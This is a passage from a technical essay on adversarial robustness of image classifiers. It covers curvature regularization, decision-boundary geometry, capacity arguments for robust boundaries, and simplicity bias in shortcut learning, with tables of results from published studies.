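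The geometry differed just as sharply. Qin and colleagues measured the largest gap, within the permitted changes to an image, between the actual loss and a linear prediction from the gradient at that image. The gap was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. The weakly trained networks had a jagged loss surface on which a few gradient steps failed to find the adversarial examples that existed nearby. Because of this effect, known as gradient obfuscation, a network's accuracy under a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness.

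### Training with a penalty on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training flattens the loss. They fine-tuned an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack with $\epsilon = 4$ rose from 0.2% to 56.9%, and the curvature of its loss, averaged over 100 test images, dropped steeply. To test whether the flattening caused the robustness or only accompanied it, they tried to flatten a network's loss without training it on adversarial examples.

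Their reason for expecting this to work is a bound. Let $g$ be the length of the loss gradient at an image, $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss there, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, a change of length $\alpha$ can raise it by at most $g\alpha + \nu\alpha^2/2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives a distance within which no attack can succeed:

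$$\alpha = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

The table shows this distance for $c = 1$.

| Gradient length $g$ | No curvature | Curvature $\nu = 4$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.59 |

Curvature shortens the guaranteed safe distance and limits how much a gentler slope can increase it. Removing all the curvature cannot raise this distance above $c/g$, which can still be small, as it is for the flat classifier for cats and dogs.

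*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses an upper bound on a network's curvature to certify a radius within which no attack can change the label. It proposes adding two terms to training. One rewards larger certified radii, and the other penalizes the curvature bound itself, which requires less computation.

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, curvature regularization or CURE, starts from the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The aim is to make the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$ small. Computing the whole matrix for every image would be far too slow. But the sum equals the average of $\lVert Hz \rVert^2$ over random directions $z$, and $Hz$ is just the rate at which the gradient changes along $z$. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

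$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Because the two gradients come from points a step $h$ apart, the method also works for ReLU networks.

Only a few eigenvalues are large, so most random directions would reveal little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore look in one direction where they expect a lot of curvature. The gradient points fairly close to the most curved direction. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. They set $z$ to the sign of each component of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and add a multiple of

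$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2$$

to the ordinary loss. Starting from a trained network, they train for 20 more passes through the data and raise $h$ gradually from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. Each update takes two gradient calculations, against around ten for strong adversarial training.

The results were good for a method that needs so little compute. Each cell below gives accuracy on unmodified images, then accuracy under attack, with $\epsilon = 8$ for CIFAR-10 and 12 for SVHN.

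| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.6% / 0.0% | 96.3% / 0.9% |
| CURE | 81.2% / 36.3% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 91.1% / 28.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% / 43.7% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 93% / 33% |

CURE's robustness has held up under better attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients and so doesn't depend on a smooth loss. Of 49 published networks, eight had accuracy under AutoAttack more than 30 percentage points below their original evaluations. The CURE WideResNet's accuracy fell only 2.9 points, from 41.4% to 38.5%. In the same test, however, a standard adversarially trained network scored 44.0%, and the best defence listed scored 59.5%.

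Those networks differed in more than their training objective. Qin and colleagues compared the methods more closely by retraining one architecture with each. Under their strongest attack, CURE reached 45.4% accuracy and adversarial training 48.8%. Their own method, which penalizes both the loss's largest departure from linearity and its slope, reached 51.1%. On ImageNet, with $\epsilon = 4$, its accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. So a penalty on non-linearity can match or beat adversarial training, at least for small perturbations. With $\epsilon = 16$, neither method exceeded 7%.

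### The boundary before and after adversarial training

All of these experiments concern the curvature of the loss, which differs from that of the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself. They used two ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially with perturbations of length up to 0.5. Their measurements used 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly.

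For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest change that flips the label. They then repeated the search, each time requiring the change to be perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. The table shows how many of 100 images kept their label after a change of a given length in the first or the tenth direction. I calculated these counts from the accuracies they list.

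| Length of change | Normal, 1st | Adversarial, 1st | Normal, 10th | Adversarial, 10th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the images. The median margin was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the normal network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one.

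The boundary was also close in many directions. In the normal network, a change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions flipped the classification of every image. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and found that the distance to the boundary grew smoothly, at a slowing rate, as they added dimensions. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or behind thin spikes in the boundary that a little smoothing might remove.

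The curvature measurements used 50 of the images and ten directions per image, in versions of the networks with smooth units. Adversarial training flattened the boundary midway between pairs of test images, and more strongly next to the images. The difference was smaller for random directions alone. Near an image, the normally trained network's boundary bent away from it on average.

They repeated the measurements on a much larger WideResNet-70. The two normally trained networks had almost the same boundary distances. The larger of the two adversarially trained networks had somewhat greater distances, as its higher robustness would suggest. Curvature looked similar in both architectures, though they checked only ten images for the larger network. Training method mattered considerably more than architecture or test accuracy. This conclusion is based on four CIFAR-10 networks with one training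 run each, but similar experiments on handwritten digits, with five runs per training method, gave largely consistent results.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a flatter boundary, but for eight of the ten classes it had a more even mix of other classes near its images, so it was not simpler in every respect.

### Whether flattening causes robustness

In these networks, the flatter decision boundaries were also farther from the inputs, so flatness correlated with adversarial robustness. The measurements can't show that one caused the other, because adversarial training changed both.

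Adversarial training must have pushed the boundary back as well as flattening it, because flattening alone doesn't seem to increase the margin. Straightening the boundary around the point nearest to an image doesn't change the margin if that point stays where it is. Where the boundary bends away from the image, as it tended to in the normal network, straightening it brings its other parts closer.

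CURE does not isolate the effect of boundary curvature, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded from it that the drop in curvature drives the robustness. Its penalty acts on how the loss gradient changes as an image moves roughly straight towards the boundary, while boundary curvature concerns movement along the boundary. The penalty also favours gentler slopes in the classifier's score. The cat-and-dog classifier's boundary has no curvature, but if a sigmoid turns its score into a probability $p$ for "cat", its loss has a curvature of $p(1-p)\lVert w \rVert^2$ in the steepest direction. Smaller weights would lower the penalty without flattening the boundary.

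In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separate curvature from slope by dividing the curvature of the loss by its slope. A function therefore doesn't count as less curved merely because its slope is smaller. To lower this normalized curvature, they replace ReLU with a smooth function whose curvature the network can adjust, penalize that curvature, and limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The table compares this method with others on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

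| Training | Slope | Normalized curvature | Unmodified | Attack, length 0.1 | Attack, length 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Flattening | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Smooth units and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Flattening and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
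| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Two of the methods reduced curvature to about 70, nearly the level of adversarial training, but left the slope roughly unchanged. One gained about 2 points of accuracy against changes of length 0.1 and the other gained about half a point, while adversarial training gained 27. CURE had more curvature than either method but gained 24 points. It also cut the slope by more than half, so its success is weak evidence that reducing curvature alone improves robustness.

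Curvature did matter once the slope was small. Adding the flattening to the slope penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at length 0.1 and by 4.6 points at length 0.2, even though the slope increased slightly. The larger gain at length 0.2 fits the quadratic bound, in which curvature's contribution grows with the square of the length and the slope's grows only in proportion to it.

The table has no network with a small slope and its original curvature. Even on its own, the slope penalty cut the curvature by two thirds, so we can't tell how much a gentler slope would achieve alone. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robustness needs both a small slope and low curvature, and their results fit that view. However, they tested fairly small perturbations compared with 0.5, a common size in CIFAR-10 tests.

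Penalising the loss's departure from linearity also partly penalises its slope. Qin and colleagues prove that, for the usual loss and under reasonable approximations, a small departure from linearity forces the slope to be small too, provided the network gives the correct class a decent probability. This complicates one of their results that seems to favour flattening. They trained a network with only the non-linearity penalty, without the slope term, using two attack steps. It kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps left 0%.

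Some evidence suggests that lower curvature helps within adversarial training. Networks trained this way often overfit, which makes them less robust on new images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely mitigate this overfitting. Together, the experiments suggest that lowering curvature contributes to robustness when something else keeps the slope small, but does little on its own.

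The training data partly determines a network's margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, measured margins separately for coarse and fine patterns in images. On ImageNet, the boundary was much closer in the directions of coarse patterns than in those of fine ones. When they trained a new network on images with the coarse and fine patterns swapped, the margins roughly swapped too.

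On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the original images had similar margins for both kinds of pattern. A network trained on images with the fine patterns removed had much larger margins in the fine-pattern directions, and training an existing network on these filtered images for a few extra rounds had the same effect. Neither experiment used a curvature penalty. The boundary moved away in those directions because the training images no longer contained anything there that could help distinguish the classes.

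## Whether robust classification needs a more complex boundary

Adversarially trained networks have flatter decision boundaries near their data than ordinary networks do. But since 2017, several research groups have argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network and more training data.

### Separating balls instead of points

Suppose ten red points lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (9, 9), and ten blue points lie at (0, 1), (1, 2) and so on up to (9, 10). A straight line between the two rows gives every point a margin of 0.35. No boundary can give every point a margin above 0.5, because each red point has a blue neighbour at distance 1. Reaching 0.5 takes a staircase of 19 straight pieces midway between neighbouring points. A classifier that has to tolerate changes of length 0.3 can therefore use the line, but one that has to tolerate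 changes of 0.45 needs many bends.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues that robust classification needs a more complex boundary because the boundary must put a whole ball of altered inputs around each training point on the correct side, not just the point itself. In the paper's experiments, networks had to be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes the same effect as a shrinking gap between the classes. In its example, balls of radius 0.45 around points from two classes leave gaps of only 0.1, and a network with enough capacity to separate the points may not have enough to separate the balls. It adds that firmer conclusions need more research.

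But a boundary with more bends doesn't always need more capacity. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same arrangement of points. The staircase looks complicated only in the original coordinates. One rule that produces it rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number and labels the point red if their sum is even. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. By this measure, the class of rounding rules in the paper's proof has no more capacity than the class of straight lines.

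In high dimensions, separating points can be very different from separating balls around them. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) gives an example in which one class contains only the origin and the other contains one point on each axis, at distance 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the two classes by checking whether the coordinates add up to more than 0.5. A single unit can compute this boundary, but its margin is only 0.009. A sphere of radius 0.5 around the origin would give every point a margin of 0.5.

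A network can't get near this margin with a narrow first layer. A layer with $m$ units computes $m$ weighted sums of the $d$ inputs, so some changes to the input leave every sum the same. However one chooses the weights, a change no longer than $\sqrt{m/d}$ turns at least one axis point into an input that the layer can't distinguish from the origin. An attacker can split this change between the two points. If $\rho$ is the required radius as a fraction of the largest possible one, the layer therefore needs

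$$m \ge \rho^2 d$$

units. In the example, half the maximum radius takes at least 768 units.

Kim and colleagues also prove that robustness requires almost no extra capacity when the radius is small enough. For 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, however, their formula requires a radius below a ten-millionth of the largest possible one. These are worst-case results about fitting training points, so they don't establish how much capacity is needed for photographs.

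### The threshold R*

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones derived a threshold for real images from the data alone. They take a training image $x'$ with $d$ pixel values and find its $d$ nearest neighbours in another class. A single flat surface can separate $x'$ from all of these neighbours, unless the points line up in an unusual way.

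Next, they consider every weighted average of the neighbours, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. These averages form the neighbours' convex hull. Let $\bar{x}$ be the point of the hull closest to $x'$. If a flat surface has all the neighbours on one side, it has $\bar{x}$ on that side too. A classifier that gives $\bar{x}$ the same class as $x'$ therefore can't separate $x'$ from its neighbours with one flat surface. Two distances decide whether robustness demands this:

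$$r' = \lVert x' - \bar{x} \rVert, \qquad r = \lVert x' - x_1 \rVert$$

where $x_1$ is the nearest neighbour. Robustness up to a radius of $r'$ means that $\bar{x}$ must keep the class of $x'$. But the radius can't exceed $r/2$, or the balls around $x'$ and $x_1$ would overlap. So the problem arises when $r'$ is less than $r/2$. For the origin and its axis points, $r'$ is 0.018 and $r/2$ is 0.5.

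Each image has one hull point for every other class. The threshold $R^*$ is the smallest $r'$ in the dataset, and Kienitz and colleagues compare it with half the smallest $r$. They call a hull point globally critical if its $r'$ is below half the smallest $r$ in the dataset, and locally critical if its $r'$ is below half the $r$ of its own image.

| Dataset | $R^*$ | Half the smallest nearest-neighbour distance | Globally critical points | Locally critical points |
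| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 0.255 | 0.788 | 2,501 (0.4%) | 132,061 (20%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 1.375 | 132 (0.03%) | 26,608 (5.9%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0 | 811 (0.2%) |
| MNIST | 1.654 | 1.199 | 0 | 0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.525 and 1.003 for SVHN, which doesn't change the order.) Some images in SVHN and CIFAR-10 therefore require a bend in the boundary at radii that are still possible. The comparison doesn't prove this for any image in the two simpler datasets.

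The threshold is lenient because it allows for a ball around $x'$ but not around its neighbours. If the neighbours have balls of the same size, a flat surface fails once the radius exceeds $r'/2$. In the tightest MNIST case, $r'/2$ is 0.83, well below 1.199, so even on MNIST the boundary may need to bend locally.

The whole boundary may not become more complex, because an ordinary network's boundary isn't flat and may already bend in the right places. Kienitz and colleagues assume that a local increase in complexity produces a global one. They also use very large neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10, the 3,072 nearest neighbours make up 61% of a class's 5,000 training images.

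Kienitz and colleagues took thirteen published robust networks and retrained the same architectures in the ordinary way. They then used the networks to classify the 132 globally critical points from CIFAR-10. In the four pairs reported in detail, the robust networks gave between 79% and 94% of these points the same class as the original image, while the ordinary networks did so for 50% to 62%. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

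This is rather weak evidence. All 132 points lie within 1.375 of a training image, and robust networks are supposed to keep their answers under small changes, so the result partly measures robustness again. The ordinary networks also kept the class about half the time, so if they classify the neighbours correctly, their boundaries must bend near many of these points too. Most of the critical points are heavily blurred pictures with no recognizable object, as one might expect from averages of many photographs. It isn't clear that a good classifier should give such a picture the original label.

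Kienitz and colleagues therefore also take $R^*$ to be the radius beyond which training introduces wrong labels. They tested this by adding the 26,608 locally critical images to the CIFAR-10 training set, each with the label of its original. Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage points on images with four types of noise, but fell on the ordinary test set and on five of seven other corruptions, including fog and two kinds of blur.

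### Boundaries that are simpler than they should be

Sanyal and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, in which ordinary training produces a boundary that is too simple. They scattered clusters of points from two classes over a plane and trained three ReLU networks on them, two with two layers (of 100 or 1,000 units each) and one with four layers of 100 units. They compared these networks with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. All three networks had much simpler boundaries than this rule. Their boundaries also passed closer to some clusters, which made the networks easier to attack.

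Among networks trained on clusters arranged like the staircase example, the adversarially trained one had the most complex boundary and the largest margin. A network that learned a separate class for every cluster came second on both measures, and one with ordinary training came last. Training on finer classes also helped on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to broader groups. Under attack, a network trained on the 100 classes misidentified the group less often than one trained on the groups directly, at every attack size tested. These results support the capacity argument, but the researchers compared complexity by looking at plots of two-dimensional data.

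A nearest-neighbour rule isn't always a good model of robustness either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that it fails on a dataset of two concentric spheres. If the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, then in high dimensions two random points on the outer sphere are usually about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is usually only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. The rule therefore assigns most points on the outer sphere to the inner one.

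### An almost perfect ellipsoid

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced these two spheres, in 500 dimensions, as a task for neural networks. The ideal boundary is a third sphere between them, about as simple as a curved boundary can be.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. It made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it, keeping every altered point on its original sphere so that its correct label stayed the same. From points on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

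A second network squared its hidden values instead of applying ReLU. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, and after a suitable rotation it answers "inner" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

This is correct everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 values were in that range. With a million training points, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the 500 values were outside the range (a figure caption in the paper says 394).

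For example, suppose half the values are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of directions, which gives a sum of about 0.8. The sum varies so little between random points that 1 is more than ten standard deviations away. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical point by about 0.36, shifting more of its squared length into the directions with 1.1.

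The ideal boundary here is simpler than the learned one, so not every dataset requires a complex boundary for robustness. But the learned boundary is also simple, a smooth ellipsoid specified by 500 numbers and an orientation, and it still has errors close to ordinary points.

For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the error rate limits robustness, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

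$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million only raises the limit to 0.23. In a comparison of 60 training runs, networks with very different architectures all came close to this limit.

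The limit probably doesn't explain the errors of image classifiers. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images but whose average distance from the images was 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. There is therefore much more room to improve robustness on images without first reducing ordinary error.

Another of their experiments does support the capacity argument, because it shows that a network far too small to classify every point correctly can still make very few errors. In 2,000 dimensions, they trained a quadratic network with half the hidden units it needed to avoid all errors. Its estimated error rates were about $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one.

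### Whether capacity and data can remove the errors

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes the 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but that the function mislabels. He thought no feasible amount of computing power would remove them.

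Christiano guessed that the smallest network that classifies all slightly altered images correctly is larger than the smallest one that classifies most of them correctly. He also thought adversarial training would probably succeed with enough capacity and data. The undersized quadratic network and Kim and colleagues' lower bounds both fit the first part of his guess. Kim and colleagues also prove that robust networks exist at a large enough size, but not that training would find them.

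He also argued that safety might not require an exact boundary. A system could stay well clear of irreversible actions, even if that meant refusing some harmless ones. In the staircase example, suppose only mistakes about red points are dangerous. Moving the straight line almost up to the blue points gives the red points a margin of nearly 0.7, more than the staircase does. Protecting one class can therefore require a much simpler boundary than protecting both, if errors about the other class are acceptable. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could get such a system to defer reliably to human judgement.

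Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what extra capacity and data achieve on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images. To the results they fitted a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

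where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. Larger networks shrink the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces $E$.

Their best network, trained on 300 million artificial images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with $\epsilon = 8$. The previous record was 71%, and the best defence in the 2020 comparison had scored 59.5%. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the alterations had changed what the picture showed. Much of the remaining 10% may therefore be images whose original labels are no longer right, and no classifier should be expected to reproduce those labels.

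Errors on this benchmark shrink with capacity and data, as Christiano predicted, but the compute required is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 25,000 high-end chips running for some 3,000 years. They extrapolate from training runs about a billion times smaller, and better algorithms could reduce the figure a lot. But the estimate is for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and very small pictures.

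*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano's view, partly because attacks on robust image networks can also change what people see. One reader replied that adversarial training only treats symptoms of the problem, not its cause. The training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make, and it assumes that none of them alters the correct label. A powerful search for highly rated plans isn't limited to small changes, and people may not know the correct ratings of the plans it finds. The benchmark results don't address this part of the disagreement.

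### Flat near the data, complex overall

A boundary can become flatter near the data and more complex overall at the same time. In the staircase example, the boundary point nearest to each red or blue point lies in the middle of a straight piece, so the curvature there is 0. Suppose ordinary training had found the diagonal line, but with small ripples that rise and fall by 0.01 and repeat every 0.1 units. The curvature of this line would reach about 39, but it would be only 9% longer than a straight line, while the staircase is 41% longer. Replacing the rippled line with the staircase would remove the fine ripples and add large bends, making the boundary less complex as measured by curvature near the data but more complex as measured by length.

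Adversarial training may do something similar to real networks. Keeping the boundary out of a ball around each training point prevents small folds close to that point, but it can force the boundary to turn between balls. This would fit the results of Paiton and colleagues, who usually found a more varied mix of classes near images after adversarial training.

A larger margin also directly limits one type of curvature. Paiton and colleagues note that the boundary, at its nearest point to an input, can't curve around the input more tightly than a sphere centred on the input and passing through that point. This curvature can't exceed 5 with a margin of 0.2, or about 1.4 with a margin of 0.7. The limit can explain only part of the flattening, because it doesn't apply where the boundary bends away from the input, as it tended to in the ordinary network.

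Measuring boundary volume before and after adversarial training would test overall complexity more directly. Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout rather than adversarial training.

Robust networks can also avoid some of the extra complexity by not fitting mislabelled or unusual training examples. The capacity argument assumes that every training point gets its own ball, but Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misclassify some training points. They gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images was almost 100% after ordinary training, 97% after adversarial training with changes of length 0.25, and 86% with changes of length 1. Some of the images that the robust networks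 failed to fit had wrong labels, but others were correctly labelled pictures of unusual animals. The networks also misclassified similar animals in the test set, so part of the simplification reduced ordinary accuracy.

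## Simple rules that fail after a shift

Spurious correlations can cause errors even on unaltered inputs, such as a photograph of a duck on a lawn. In the Waterbirds training images, the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. A rule based on the background can probably use broad patches of blue and green, while a rule based on the bird has to recognize beaks, feet and plumage in many poses. If training favours simple functions, it may well produce the background rule, a shortcut that fails when the background no longer predicts the label.

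This explanation of shortcuts assumes that networks pick the simplest predictive feature even when other features predict the label just as well, and that spurious features are usually simpler than reliable ones. Researchers can test the first assumption with artificial data, but the second may hold for one dataset and fail for another.

### One threshold against four

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone. The simplest feature in the study was between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The more complex features had five or seven bands that alternate between the classes, which require four or six thresholds respectively.

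In the main dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-band features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, so no single input number corresponded to a feature.

To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their link with the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table gives results for networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units.

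| Features | Simplest feature shuffled | All other features shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 linear, 49 five-band | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 linear, 249 five-band | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 five-band, 49 seven-band | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1 five-band, 249 seven-band | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when it was one of 250. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy. The lower two rows show that the preference isn't only for linear features, since the networks used five-band features rather than seven-band ones.

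Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so a network that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of 49 seven-band features still predicted the label perfectly. For each of six networks, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. All six had a test accuracy of 94 to 95%, and shuffling the banded features made almost no difference. Their training accuracy was 98 to 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the uninformative examples instead of learning a banded feature that would have classified them correctly. The preference for simplicity therefore lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift.

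### Digits joined to photographs

In a test with images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit zero with photographs of cars, and the other paired the digit one with photographs of trucks. They trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on 50,000 of these pairs.

All four networks still scored 1.00 when the photographs were shuffled, but only 0.50 to 0.53 when the digits were shuffled. The appendix to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* repeats the test with other digits and with pictures of aeroplanes and ships, and the scores with shuffled digits were between 0.50 and 0.54.

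This experiment is weaker evidence about simplicity than the one with bands, because the digit was the better predictor as well as the simpler one. The digits allowed almost perfect accuracy, while GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. Still, the photographs had no visible effect. The networks' output scores were nearly the same after shuffling, so a network was about as confident when the digit and the photograph indicated different classes. A monitor for unusually low confidence would not detect such a conflict.

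In the experiments with bands, common remedies such as changing the optimizer, activation function, dropout rate or weight decay made no difference. Averaging several networks didn't help, because they all relied on the unreliable linear feature and made the same mistakes. Starting from a network that already used the banded features helped somewhat, but further training still made it rely partly on the linear feature.

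Adversarial training made the image networks much harder to attack but left them dependent on the digits. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reports that adversarial training can remove this dependence if the attack is restricted to the digit half of the image. The attack then makes the digit unreliable during training, so the photograph is the only dependable feature left. However, this requires knowing in advance which part of the image is spurious.

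### A flat boundary with a small margin

In the data with bands, the simplest boundary is also easy to attack. Every example lies at least 0.1 from the threshold of the linear feature, but some lie barely farther than that, so a change of length about 0.1 can move them to the boundary.

Compare this with a classifier that decides by a majority vote of all 50 features. An attacker now has to change at least 25 votes. Each vote takes a change of at least 0.1, because the gaps between bands are 0.2 wide, and the features are perpendicular, so the total length is at least

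$$0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$$

The vote's margin is at least five times that of the linear rule, and at least eleven times with 250 features. Shah and colleagues give the general result that the margin of a classifier that uses all $d$ features grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the linear rule's margin stays constant.

They confirmed the weakness by searching for universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most inputs. In the data with five bands, 99.6% of the perturbation was in the linear feature. For DenseNet-121, 99.3% was in the digit's pixels. A perturbation found for one network also fooled others, as we would expect if the networks had all learned the same simple rule. The flatter boundary is again less robust, as it was with the line and the staircase.

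### Why training finds the simple feature

Shah and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network learns the simple, linear feature in a stripped-down version of their data. This feature is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The banded feature is 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The remaining inputs are noise.

When a hidden unit's weights start near zero, every example that activates it pushes its linear weight in the same direction. Positive examples with the banded feature at 1 and those with it at −1 push the banded weight in opposite directions, so their effects nearly cancel. The linear weight therefore grows steadily while the banded weight hardly moves. In the proof, the linear weight ends up roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the banded weight, and by then the network classifies almost everything correctly.

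Gradient descent may not be essential to this preference. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), earlier researchers found that training methods without gradients also favour the simple solution to Shah and colleagues' example. They estimated that it occupies about a million times more volume in the space of possible weights than the complex solution. More generally, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, so a setting that fits the data is likely to produce a simple function whenever one fits.

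In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to a broader family of data. The features must be independent of each other within each class. Exactly one feature, the linear one, must separate the classes with a single threshold, and at least one other must separate them perfectly in a more complicated way. They prove that if training converges, the output of an infinitely wide network depends only on the linear feature, however many other features there are.

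Their proof uses the fact that training maximizes the "margin", meaning the score gap with the total size of the weights held fixed. This is compatible with the finding that networks end up with small margins in the sense of distance to the boundary, because a single linear feature can produce a large score gap and still leave the boundary close to the data. The theorem also requires the linear feature to separate the classes by a distance of at least 2, while the others separate them by at most 1, so the linear feature has an advantage in size as well as simplicity.

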